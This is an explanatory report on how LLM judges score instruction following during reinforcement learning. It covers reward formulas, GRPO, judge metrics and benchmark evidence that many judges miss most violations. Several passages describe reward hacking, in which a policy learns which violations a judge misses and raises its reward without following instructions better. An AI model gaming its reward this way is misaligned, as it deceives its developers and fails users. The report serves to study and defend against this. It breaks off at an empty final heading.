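# Missed violations in LLM-judged rewards for instruction following

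## How instruction following is rewarded in training

Instruction following is a language model's ability to meet the requirements in a user's request. Developers train it partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model being trained (the policy) writes responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make higher-reward responses more likely. For some requirements, a short program can compute the reward. For others, developers ask a second large language model (LLM), called an LLM judge, whether the response complies. Judges sometimes reject responses that comply, but the worse error for training is the missed violation, in which the judge passes a response that breaks a requirement and the policy is rewarded for breaking it.

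### Hard and soft constraints

A user might give a model this prompt: "Write a product description for a travel mug. Use at most 60 words, include the word 'leakproof', and keep the tone playful." The prompt contains one task and three constraints. The word limit and the keyword are hard constraints, meaning code can check them. The tone is a soft constraint, because judging it requires interpreting what the text means and how it sounds.

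*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the benchmark that made hard constraints a standard test of language models. Its 541 prompts draw on 25 types of checkable instruction, such as a minimum number of sentences, a list of forbidden words, output in JSON and a ban on commas. IFEval is designed to avoid human raters, who are slow and expensive, and model raters, whose verdicts may be wrong. It leaves out instructions that have no clear standard; the paper's example is "write with a funny tone".

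A rule checker is a program that returns pass or fail for a hard constraint, and most are very short. In *VerIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) had a language model write theirs in Python, then checked the scripts by hand and found almost no errors. For the mug, the length checker would be a single line, `len(response.split()) <= 60`, which splits the response at the spaces, counts the pieces and checks that there are at most 60. The keyword checker would search the response for the string "leakproof", ignoring case. It would also accept a description that called the mug "not leakproof", because it only checks that the string is present.

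Rule checkers also make mistakes. Zhou and colleagues describe an instruction to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake". If a model complies but puts the sentence in bold, a plain string comparison fails because of the asterisks that mark bold type. They therefore added a second, looser score, which also checks versions of the response with these marks, the first line or the last line removed, and accepts the response if any version passes. This score can accept a response that breaks the instruction, because removing the first line may bring an overlong response under its word limit.

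The classification of constraints as hard or soft also varies slightly. Peng and colleagues list length, format and keywords as hard constraints when describing their method, but their data statistics count format as soft because some format requirements, such as a hierarchical structure, are difficult to check in Python. The general practice of using programs for some constraints and LLM judges for others has lasted, though. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes much the same arrangement in evaluation, where programs check explicit constraints on length, keywords and format, and LLM judges apply rubrics written for a particular task.

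### Why judges entered training

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is right, worked well for mathematics and code. Its first notable use for instruction following, in the openly released Tülu 3 models, rewarded only hard constraints. Peng and colleagues considered the resulting gains limited and attributed this partly to the neglect of soft constraints.

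A code-only reward would leave out most of the constraints in VerInstruct, the training set built by Peng and colleagues. The set holds about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each. Soft constraints (format, content and style) make up 77.7% of the total, and hard constraints (length and keywords) make up 22.3%. Peng and colleagues took existing pairs of instructions and responses, had a language model write constraints that each response already met, and added these to the instruction. A script derived the length constraints from the actual length of the response, since language models handle length badly. *Precision over Diversity* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which used the same data, gives the split as a share of instances, but the statistics that Peng and colleagues published count constraints.

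When Peng and colleagues trained a model with rule checkers alone, its score on CFBench, a benchmark of mixed constraints, fell from 63% to 59%. Training with both rule checkers and an LLM judge raised it to 72%. However, CFBench also relies on an LLM judge, so it is not a fully independent test of adding a judge to the reward. Zeng and colleagues later found that other models trained on the hard constraints alone did about as well as models trained on the mixture.

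*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers another reason to use judges, arguing that many real instructions are too open-ended for a script to check. Hired experts wrote its 1,645 test prompts, each with a rubric, which is a list of yes-or-no questions about the response. The rubric for a request for hiking suggestions in the Ozarks has seven questions, including whether the response recommends five to eight hikes, whether each trail name is in a bold, italic and underlined header, and whether the hikes run from shortest to longest. The expert who graded one response answered yes to six questions and no to the one about headers, which were bold but neither italic nor underlined. Someone could write a checker for this one prompt that settles some of these questions, but a judge can be given all seven as written.

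### How a judge returns a verdict

The judge is usually an ordinary language model with a fixed prompt. *CIFE* (2025), a benchmark for instructions about code, includes a typical prompt. It contains the instruction, the list of constraints and the response, with directions to consider each constraint independently, give a brief reason, and return true or false for each in a machine-readable format.

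Asking about all constraints in a single call like this is called batch judging. Pointwise judging uses a separate call for each constraint, which takes more compute. Peng and colleagues used a coarser kind of batch judging, in which the judge saw all the soft constraints of an instruction together and returned one verdict on whether the response met every one of them. Even so, judging a batch of 32 prompts with 16 responses each took about 180 seconds, roughly 80% of the time for a training step. The time judging takes partly explains why training runs use batch judging.

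The mug description has only one soft constraint, so the judge reads it and checks only whether the tone is playful.

### Combining the verdicts

The training algorithm needs one number per response. Write $v_k = 1$ if constraint $k$ passes and $v_k = 0$ if it fails, whether the verdict comes from a rule checker or a judge, and let $n$ be the number of constraints. The fractional reward is the share of constraints that pass, with optional positive weights $w_k$ for importance:

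$$R_{\text{frac}} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k v_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k}$$

With equal weights this is the plain average of the verdicts, which is how Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-RewardBench*, define the quality of a response. The all-or-nothing reward multiplies the verdicts instead:

$$R_{\text{all}} = \prod_{k=1}^{n} v_k$$

The second formula gives a reward of 1 if every constraint passes and 0 otherwise. The hiking response, which meets six of its seven constraints, would get about 0.86 under the first formula and 0 under the second.

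Fractional rewards are more common when training uses rubrics. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), the judge scores each criterion separately, and the scores are combined into a weighted total, normalized so that rewards are comparable between long and short rubrics. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this the standard choice, and *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) treats summing or averaging as the default. Some rubrics also list faults a response should avoid. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives these criteria negative weights, and the reward rises when the judge finds the fault absent.

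Zeng and colleagues use the all-or-nothing reward to penalize any partial failure. He and colleagues use it too. They compared it with a fractional reward and an even blend of the two, and all-or-nothing gave the best overall score. The reward in VerIF falls between the all-or-nothing and fractional formulas. Peng and colleagues average one verdict from the rule checkers on all the hard constraints with one from the judge on all the soft ones, so a response can earn 0, 0.5 or 1. *Rubrics as Rewards* tests a variant with no formula, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single score.

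### From reward to update

Most of these projects use rewards to train the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second model, often about as large as the one being trained, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO instead samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question, Peng and colleagues 16, and Zeng and colleagues 8.

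Each response then receives an advantage, which measures how far its reward lies above or below the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $G$ is the size of the group and std is the standard deviation. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) gives the same formula as standard, with a small constant added to the denominator for numerical stability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the group average works as a baseline because it approximates the reward the policy can expect on that prompt. Training makes every token (word or piece of a word) of a response more likely if the response's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. To keep the change small, a clip limits how much any single update gains from shifting a token's probability, and a penalty keeps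 the policy close to a reference model.

Suppose the policy writes four descriptions of the mug, A to D, and the rule checkers and the judge assess them all correctly. A meets all three constraints. B stays within the word limit and includes the keyword but is dry rather than playful. C is playful and includes the keyword but exceeds the limit at 71 words. D is within the limit but lacks the keyword and is also dry.

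| Response | At most 60 words | "Leakproof" | Playful | Fractional reward | Advantage | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | pass | 1.00 | +1.41 | 1 | +1.73 |
| B | pass | pass | fail | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | fail | pass | pass | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | pass | fail | fail | 0.33 | −1.41 | 0 | −0.58 |

Both formulas push the policy towards A. The fractional reward neither encourages nor discourages B and C, while the all-or-nothing reward discourages both. Advantages depend only on differences in reward within the group, so if all four responses had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt. For this reason, Wen and colleagues test whether judges can correctly rank several responses to one instruction, whereas earlier benchmarks mostly asked them to pick the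 better of two or the best of several.

### When the judge passes a violation

If the judge makes one mistake and passes B's dry prose as playful, B's advantage under the all-or-nothing reward rises from −0.58 to +1.00, level with A's, which drops from +1.73. Under the fractional reward, B's advantage rises from zero to +0.90, again level with A's, and C's falls from zero to −0.30 although neither its text nor its verdicts have changed. The update therefore makes dry prose more likely, and gives it the same weight as prose that does what the user asked. One such mistake would hardly matter among thousands of prompts, but some judges miss most violations. Qwen-3-32B, an open model widely used as a judge, caught only about a fifth of the non-compliant responses when Zeng and colleagues gave it soft constraints in batches. A policy that learns which violations the judge misses can raise its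 reward without getting better at following instructions, which is called reward hacking.

The literature has no single name for missed violations, and the existing terms can mislead because papers differ on which verdict counts as positive. This report treats "pass" as the positive verdict, so a missed violation is a false positive, and a wrong rejection of a compliant response is a false negative. Zhou and colleagues follow the same convention when they call the rejected bold postscript a false negative. Wen and colleagues also treat a followed constraint as the positive case, and they report a separate score for violations. Zeng and colleagues treat the violation as the positive case, so the "false negatives" they want to reduce are missed violations, which this report calls false positives. Their "recall" is the share of non-compliant responses that the judge catches.

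## How precision can look high while violations go uncaught

To measure a judge, developers need responses whose compliance is already known, usually because people have labelled them. They run the judge on these responses and count how often each verdict occurs with each label. Suppose 70 of 100 responses comply and 30 break a constraint. The judge passes all 70 and catches 6 of the 30 violations.

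| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 70 (correct passes) | 0 (wrong rejections) | 70 |
| Non-compliant | 24 (missed violations) | 6 (caught violations) | 30 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

About three quarters of the judge's passes are right, yet it misses four violations in five.

### Measures built from the four counts

Pass precision is the share of "pass" verdicts that are correct. It uses only the first column, where 70 of 94 verdicts are correct (74.5%). Violation recall uses only the non-compliant row, where the judge caught 6 of 30 responses (20%). The false-positive rate is the rest of that row, 24 of 30, so it always equals one minus violation recall. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checkers, defines the false-positive rate the same way, among incorrect responses only.

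In the compliant row, the pass rate is 100%. This rate corresponds to sensitivity in medical statistics, and violation recall corresponds to specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies both terms to judges.

Other measures combine the rows. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the labels. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for one class, an average that stays low if either is low. Each class has its own F1:

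$$F1_{\text{pass}} = \frac{2 \times \text{correct passes}}{2 \times \text{correct passes} + \text{errors}} \qquad F1_{\text{fail}} = \frac{2 \times \text{caught violations}}{2 \times \text{caught violations} + \text{errors}}$$

In both formulas, "errors" means missed violations plus wrong rejections. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two F1 scores. Balanced accuracy is the average of violation recall and the pass rate on compliant cases. Youden's J is the sum of those two rates minus one, so it gives the same information as balanced accuracy on a different scale.

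The table compares the example judge with an always-pass judge, an imaginary judge that passes everything, on the same 100 responses.

| Measure | Example judge | Always-pass judge |
|---|---|---|
| Pass precision | 74.5% | 70% |
| Violation recall | 20% | 0% |
| False-positive rate | 80% | 100% |
| Pass rate on compliant cases | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 76% | 70% |
| F1, pass class | 0.85 | 0.82 |
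| F1, fail class | 0.33 | 0 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Balanced accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Youden's J | 0.20 | 0 |

The precision, accuracy and pass-class F1 of a judge that never reads the response are each within six points of those of a judge that does. Wen and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting F1 separately for the pass and fail classes. Responses in their benchmark meet 74.6% of the constraints, so an always-pass judge would have a pass-class F1 of about 0.85 over the pooled verdicts and a fail-class F1 of 0. Qwen-3-32B also has a pass-class F1 of about 0.85, and only its fail-class F1 of 0.34 shows that it detects any violations.

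### Precision depends on how common violations are

Let $v$ be the share of non-compliant cases, $R$ the violation recall and $t$ the pass rate on compliant cases. Compliant cases make up a share $1-v$ of the total, and the judge passes a fraction $t$ of them, so correct passes are $t(1-v)$ of all cases. Violations make up a share $v$, and the judge passes the fraction $1-R$ that it misses, so incorrect passes are $v(1-R)$. Pass precision is the correct passes divided by all passes:

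$$\text{pass precision} = \frac{t(1-v)}{t(1-v) + v(1-R)}$$

For the example judge, precision is 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.24), or 74.5%. An always-pass judge has $t = 1$ and $R = 0$, so the denominator becomes 1 and the precision is $1-v$.

A judge that passed a random 60% of responses without reading them would have the same precision, because it would pass compliant and non-compliant responses at the same rate. Rearranging the formula shows that precision exceeds $1-v$ only when $t$ is larger than $1-R$, which means Youden's J is above zero. Readers therefore need $1-v$ for the same data to interpret a reported precision.

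Keeping the example judge fixed at $t = 1$ and $R = 0.2$ and changing only the mix of responses gives these results:

| Share of violations | Precision, always-pass judge | Precision, example judge | Accuracy, example judge | Macro-F1, example judge | Balanced accuracy, example judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 55.6% | 60% | 0.52 | 60% |
| 30% | 70% | 74.5% | 76% | 0.59 | 60% |
| 10% | 90% | 91.8% | 92% | 0.65 | 60% |
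| 5% | 95% | 96.0% | 96% | 0.66 | 60% |

The judge misses 80% of violations in every row. Its precision rises from 56% to 96% because there are fewer violations to miss, while its lead over the always-pass judge shrinks from 5.6 points to 1. Macro-F1, which people often recommend for unbalanced data, also rises.

The same thing happens with real judges. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models as judges of feedback on students' faulty programs. Most accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so overall accuracy still looked high. By the formulas above, a judge with $t = 0.96$ and $R = 0.25$ would have 91% accuracy and 94% precision on that mix.

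Anyone who knows $v$ and $t$ can also work backwards from a published precision $P$:

$$R = 1 - \frac{t(1-v)(1-P)}{vP}$$

If a judge passes every compliant response and has a precision of 90%, meaning that 90% of the responses it passes are compliant, it catches 89% of violations when half of all responses are violations, 74% when 30% are, and none when 10% are.

The dependence on $v$ can also lead developers to choose the wrong judge. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compared two judges on 1,000 labelled cases, 83 of them violations. The first caught 63 violations and wrongly failed 133 compliant cases. The second caught 47 and wrongly failed 69. The second judge scored higher on accuracy, macro-F1 and F1 for violations, but the first scored higher on balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%. A judge that passed every case would have had an accuracy of 92%, higher than either.

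Collot and colleagues recommend using balanced accuracy to select judges. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, selecting by balanced accuracy identified the best of three judges 75% of the time, against 71% for macro-F1, 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. However, they defined the best judge as the one that most accurately ranked models by how often they misbehave, which is a different task from supplying a training reward. A developer with few compliant responses to train on might reasonably prefer the judge that wrongly rejects fewer of them.

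### How many violations the estimate needs

A test of 100 responses sounds reasonably large, but the recall of 20% comes from only 30 of them. The Wilson interval, a confidence interval for proportions that works with small counts, shows how uncertain it is. With an observed share $\hat{p}$ from $n$ cases, and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, its limits are:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

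If the judge catches 6 of 30 violations, $\hat{p} = 0.2$ and the limits are 0.234 ± 0.139, or roughly 10% to 37%. The judge might therefore miss anywhere from about 63% to 90% of violations.

The more familiar interval, the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which holds only for large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against CLT-based intervals below a few hundred datapoints. If the judge had caught none of the 30 violations, this interval would have zero width, implying certainty from 30 cases, while the Wilson interval would run from 0 to 11%.

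If the judge caught 60 of 300 violations, the range for its recall would narrow to between 16% and 25%. Finding 300 violations means labelling about 1,000 responses if 30% are non-compliant, or about 6,000 if 5% are. Zeng and colleagues labelled 100 instances with hard constraints and 100 with soft ones, and only the non-compliant responses count towards recall.

Developers can label fewer responses by deliberately collecting extra violations, since recall depends only on non-compliant responses. Lee and colleagues suggest a version of this in which a pilot sample of about ten cases of each type determines how many more of each to label. But violations written for this purpose may be more obvious than those a policy produces, so recall measured on them could be too high.

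Uncertainty about the judge's recall also affects developers' estimates of a policy's progress. A judge's pass rate is $(1-R) + J(1-v)$, where $1-v$ is the true compliance rate. The example judge passes 94% of responses when 70% comply. If training raised compliance by ten points, to 80%, the pass rate would rise by only two points, to 96%.

If $t$ and $R$ are known, a standard correction recovers the true compliance rate from the observed pass rate $p$:

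$$\text{compliance} = \frac{p + R - 1}{t + R - 1}$$

With $p = 0.94$, $t = 1$ and $R = 0.2$, this gives the expected 70%. At the same pass rate, a recall of 10%, near the bottom of the Wilson interval, implies that 40% of responses comply, while a recall of 37%, near the top, implies 84%. The correction divides by Youden's J, so when J is small, small errors in the measured recall cause large errors in the result.

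### Two traps in reading papers

Papers sometimes use "precision" to mean agreement with human labels, which is accuracy. Zeng and colleagues label a column "precision" but describe the rule checker's 96% in it as its rate of agreement with human judgments. In the 100-response example, precision is 74.5% and accuracy is 76%, so a reader could easily miss the substitution. "Precision" could also mean the precision of the "fail" verdicts, which is 100% in the example because all six rejections were right.

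The formula for pass precision can help show what a paper means by "precision". On hard constraints, Zeng and colleagues give the rule checker a precision of 96% and a violation recall of 81%. If the 96% were pass precision, violations could make up at most about 18% of the responses, even if the checker passed every compliant one. A judge that always passes would then have a precision of at least 82%. Qwen-3-32B, judging the constraints in batches, has 76.5%, so it would have to pass violations at a higher rate than compliant responses, which is hard to believe of a judge that reads the text. The figures are consistent if "precision" means either agreement with the human labels or the precision of the "fail" verdicts, so it would be a mistake to compare them with $1-v$ as if they were pass precision.

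The second trap is that "FP%" can mean a share of all judgements rather than of the violations. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares several judges with the majority vote of three stronger models. It reports 82.9% agreement, 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives for GPT-4o-mini on medical prompts. The last two appear as "rates" in the caption, but the three numbers add to 100, as do those for the other judges, apart from rounding, so they must all be shares of the same total.

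Readers have to calculate the false-positive rate by dividing FP% by the share of criteria that the responses failed to meet. In the 100-response example, FP% would be 24 and the false-positive rate would be 80%.

The paper's table does not list the share of unmet criteria, but another row gives a lower bound. Qwen3-30B-A3B has an FP% of 37.1 on the same medical responses, and every false positive is an unmet criterion, so at least 37.1% of the criteria are unmet. GPT-4o-mini's false-positive rate is therefore at most 10.3 / 37.1, or about 28%. It is also higher than 10.3%, since some criteria were met.

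### What a reward designer should ask for

The two most useful numbers are violation recall and the pass rate on compliant cases, each reported with the number of labelled cases used to measure it. From these two rates, a designer can calculate precision and accuracy for any mix of responses whose share of violations is known. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) includes a similar checklist of both rates and Youden's J, all with confidence intervals.

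The labelled responses should come from the policy that the judge will reward, because the judge's error rates may differ between models' responses. Its recall can also change as training changes what the policy writes. The judge should grade the labelled responses in the same format as in training, whether batch or pointwise.

Youden's J matters for GRPO because it determines how much more reward compliant responses earn than non-compliant ones. With a single pass-or-fail reward, a compliant response earns $t$ on average and a non-compliant one earns $1-R$, so the gap is $t - (1-R)$, which is J. The gap is 1 with a perfect judge and 0.2 with the example judge. Subtracting GRPO's group average cancels any bonus that all responses share but leaves this gap, which the division by the standard deviation then rescales, as Gupta and Joshi note. In the mathematical model in *Rate or Fate?* (2026),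 the policy improves when J is positive and gets worse when it is negative.

This calculation assumes that the judge's errors depend only on whether a response complies. A real judge may always miss one kind of violation and reliably catch another, which leaves room for reward hacking. Designers should therefore also ask for recall on each type of constraint.

J can also be the same for judges with opposite faults. Suppose a second judge catches every violation but passes only 20% of compliant responses. Its J is 0.20, the same as the example judge's. On the 100 responses, its precision is 100% and its accuracy is 44%, while the example judge's are 74.5% and 76%. The second judge would withhold reward from most of the responses the policy should learn from.

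Research has not settled which type of error is worse in general. Gupta and Joshi report that false positives did more harm than false negatives at equal J in the *Rate or Fate?* experiments. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also swapped the two error rates, but concludes that its results do not show that either type is worse in general. One reason is that swapping the rates also changes accuracy, unless compliant and non-compliant cases are equally common.

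Ranking measures add information because GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, while recall and precision ignore which responses share a prompt. Kendall's tau is the number of response pairs the judge orders correctly minus the number it orders incorrectly, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from +1 for a perfect ranking to −1 for a reversed one. Wen and colleagues use tau-b, a version that adjusts for ties.

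Four more descriptions of the travel mug, E to H, all contain the keyword but are dry rather than playful. E and F stay within the word limit, while G and H exceed it. A rule checker checks the length and the keyword, and one of two LLM judges, P or Q, checks the tone. Judge P passes all four on tone. Judge Q correctly fails E and F on tone but passes G and H.

| Responses | Correct fractional reward | With judge P | With judge Q |
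|---|---|---|---|
| E and F (within the limit) | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| G and H (over the limit) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

On tone, P's violation recall is zero and Q's is 50%. Yet P's rewards are in the correct order (tau-b of 1) and produce the same advantages as a perfect judge's would. Q's rewards are all equal, so the policy learns nothing about the word limit from this group.

Recall still matters when a judge has a good ranking score, since P would never discourage dry prose. The comparison between P and Q also depends on how training combines the verdicts. Under the all-or-nothing reward, all four responses should get 0. Q gives them 0, but P gives E and F a reward of 1, which pushes the policy towards dry descriptions. Designers should calculate ranking scores with the same reward formula that training will use.

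## How often judges miss violations, measured against human labels

In ordinary model responses labeled by people, the open models that developers often use as judges miss most violations, and strong commercial judges miss a third or more. But when a model breaks a constraint on purpose, judges catch almost every case. The measured error rate seems to depend heavily on where the violations come from.

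### Where known violations come from

Many testers collect natural responses by giving a model ordinary prompts, then ask people to label them. The violations in these responses are the kind that a policy produces in training, including near misses. In one example from *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026), a small model had to write two sentences without the letter "e". Its sentence about sunlight on a pond complied, but its sentence about a fox near a lone tree did not. Collecting enough of these violations takes a lot of labelling.

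A cheaper method is to ask a model to break a constraint deliberately and label the response a violation. These violations may be more obvious than natural ones. If the constraint is to describe a travel mug playfully, a model told to break it might write something like a safety notice, whereas a policy that tries to be playful and fails writes flat advertising copy. A test on deliberate violations therefore shows whether a judge can recognise a clear breach, but not how many of a policy's own violations it would catch.

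Testers can also create violations from existing responses, either by editing a compliant response until it breaks a constraint or by pairing a response with a different instruction. If only one phrase has changed, the tester knows what caused a change of verdict. But the test covers only the kinds of violation that the tester thought of. For this reason, *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoided artificial mismatches and used only failures that models produced on their own.

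To test judges' stability, Lee, Koh and colleagues reworded or rearranged responses without changing which constraints they met. The judges changed their verdicts 3.6% to 7.5% of the time.

People make labelling errors too, so testers usually have several people label the same cases and report kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Raw agreement can mislead when nearly every case complies. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) compared an LLM judge with rule checkers on 2,981 items and found 96.3% agreement but a kappa of only 0.16. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 95.6% agreement.

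### Recall on natural responses

Zeng and colleagues took 100 instances with hard constraints from IFEval and 100 with soft constraints from CFBench, and had the model they planned to train write the responses. Three experts labelled these blind. Kappa was 0.91 for the hard constraints and 0.78 for the soft ones, and a senior researcher settled the serious disagreements. With batch judging, four judges had these results on the soft constraints:

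| Judge | "Precision" | Violation recall | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.3% | 63.8% | 36.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 78.2% | 33.1% | 66.9% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 74.5% | 20.9% | 79.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 71.8% | 12.3% | 87.7% |

The "precision" column may show agreement with the human labels rather than pass precision, but the difference hardly matters for the soft constraints. Either way, all four rows are consistent with a test set with about 30% violations and judges that pass nearly every compliant case. On such a test set, a judge that passes everything would score about 70% in that column, and Qwen-2.5-32B scores only about two points higher. Qwen-3-32B closely resembles the example judge from the previous section.

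The paper does not report how many violations the experts found. If each recall is a simple share of those violations, there must be more than 100, because no share of 100 or fewer rounds to 33.1%. The experts may therefore have labelled each constraint separately, although the recall figures could also be averages over repeated runs.

If there were 150 violations, the 95% Wilson intervals would be 56% to 71% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 15% to 28% for Qwen-3-32B and 8% to 19% for Qwen-2.5-32B. Gemini's lead over the other two is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference between the two Qwen models might be.

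IF-RewardBench, the benchmark by Wen and colleagues, is much larger, with 842 instructions and 6,011 responses from 16 models. Where an instruction came with a checking script, the script supplied the labels. For the rest, 22 trained students labelled the responses. Two students judged each response independently, and an inspector resolved differences. Kappa was 0.67 in the first round and 0.87 in a later cross-check.

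To create ranking problems, Wen and colleagues kept a response only if it beat or lost to another response to the same instruction. One response beat another if it did at least as well on every constraint and better on at least one. Every instruction therefore has at least one violation among its responses, which would not be true of an ordinary sample.

A separate group of people repeated the task to provide a human baseline. The table gives F1 scores for this group and several judges, along with a rough estimate of violation recall. The estimate comes from solving the two F1 formulas for the underlying counts, given that 25.4% of the constraints are violated.

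| Judge | F1, followed constraints | F1, violated constraints | Estimated violation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.923 | 0.744 | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 37% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.853 | 0.336 | 24% |
| Always-pass judge | 0.855 | 0 | 0% |

These estimates are rough because Wen and colleagues calculated F1 for each instruction and then averaged the scores, while the formulas assume pooled verdicts. The always-pass score of 0.855 also assumes pooled verdicts, and averaging by instruction would probably lower it slightly. Even so, Qwen-3-32B's estimated recall of 24% is close to the 20.9% that Zeng and colleagues measured on different prompts with different annotators.

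Seven of the ten open models in the benchmark score no higher on followed constraints than the always-pass judge, which has an F1 of 0.855. On violated constraints, the open models' F1 ranges from 0.151 for Qwen-2.5-7B to 0.531 for GLM-4.6.

People who repeated the labelling missed an estimated third of the recorded violations, so careful readers must disagree about some of the violations that the judges were counted as missing. Gemini 3 Pro's F1 on violated constraints is only 0.063 below the human F1, whereas Qwen-3-32B's is 0.408 below it. Ambiguous labels could therefore explain much of Gemini's shortfall but very little of Qwen's.

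Pan and colleagues focused on cases that judges find difficult. Four judge models graded all the criteria for each response in one batch, and the researchers discarded every criterion on which the four agreed. The same models then graded each remaining criterion on its own. The criteria on which they now agreed formed an easy set of 2,034 items. If they still disagreed, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, reviewed their arguments, and the criterion joined a hard set of 1,452 items if both reviewers reached the same verdict.

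Most of RubricEval's labels therefore come from models. People checked 160 of them and agreed with 85.0%, for a kappa of 0.702.

On the hard set, balanced accuracy ranged from 55.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 84.8% for o3, which had helped set the labels. A judge that passed every response would score 50%. GPT-4o, a common judge in instruction-following benchmarks, scored 84.4% on the easy set and 56.0% on the hard set.

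These scores show that judges are unreliable on disputed criteria, but balanced accuracy does not show whether they pass too much or fail too much. The selection also removed any violation that all four judges passed in the first round. RubricEval therefore cannot measure the violations that judges all miss, which adding a second judge would not fix.

### Judges released in 2026

MCJudgeBench includes three judges released in 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the small open model Qwen3.5-4B. People labelled 653 constraints from 141 instructions, using "yes" for a constraint that the response clearly met, "no" for one that it clearly broke or ignored, and "partial" for anything in between. Three annotators labelled the same tenth of the instances and agreed with a kappa of 0.88. The final labels were 555 yes, 33 partial and 65 no, so a judge that always answered "yes" would be 85.0%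 accurate.

Lee, Koh and colleagues tested seven models in 11 configurations, some with reasoning and some without. Only three configurations beat 85.0%, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 85.8%. Macro-F1, averaged here over the three labels, separates the judges better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning scored highest at 0.637, while always answering "yes" would score 0.31.

A judge can have low accuracy on this benchmark by being too strict as well as by being too lenient. GPT-5.2 without reasoning mislabeled 147 constraints, but only 98 constraints had a human label other than "yes", so it must have marked down at least 49 constraints that the responses fully met.

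The judges handled partial compliance worst. Of the cases that humans labelled "partial", most judges labelled more "yes" than "partial". In a pass-or-fail reward, each of those "yes" verdicts becomes a lenient pass, a "pass" on a criterion that the response meets only in part. If only "no" labels count as violations, the violation share is 10%. Including the partial cases raises it to 15% and would probably lower the judges' measured recall. Two studies of the same judge could therefore report different recall because they treat partial compliance differently.

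Judges can also change their verdicts when the test is repeated. Lee, Koh and colleagues ran each judge five times with random sampling. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning changed its verdict at least once on 2.9% of constraints, compared with 35.4% for the small open model Llama 3.2 3B. A single run of an unstable judge gives only a rough idea of which violations it will miss during training.

Kruthof found a much larger gap between people and judges. Seven models wrote research proposals from briefs that each listed five to eight requirements. In some conversations, the user then pushed for more novelty or a stronger design over several turns. Kruthof calls the requirements hard constraints because a proposal must meet them, but code could check fewer than half of them. The judges were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both released in 2026.

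Four volunteers, including Kruthof, rated proposals without knowing which model had written them. The volunteers and the judge both rated whether the proposals satisfied, stretched or violated 486 requirements. People marked 27 as violated, while the judge marked none. People marked 61 as either stretched or violated, and the judge marked 26, so the judge found at most 43% of the problems that people found.

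The pattern was similar for whole proposals. People found at least one violation in 30 of 109 proposals. When a score of 2 or less on a scale from 0 to 4 counted as a flag, the judge caught 5 of those 30 and wrongly flagged 2 of the other 79. Its recall was 17%, with a Wilson interval of 7% to 34%, which is low even at the upper end.

Part of the gap depends on how strictly a judge scores. On average, GPT-5.4 scored the same proposals 0.535 points lower than Claude Opus 4.6. After the user pushed for improvements, GPT-5.4 scored 26.6% of proposals below 3, compared with 4.3% for Opus 4.6. A stricter judge or a higher cut-off would have caught more violations, but probably also rejected more compliant proposals.

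The volunteers also saw each proposal without the closing checklist in which the model assessed its own compliance, so they and the judge may not have read exactly the same text. The counts need replication because there were only four raters, one of them the study's author.

### Violations written on request

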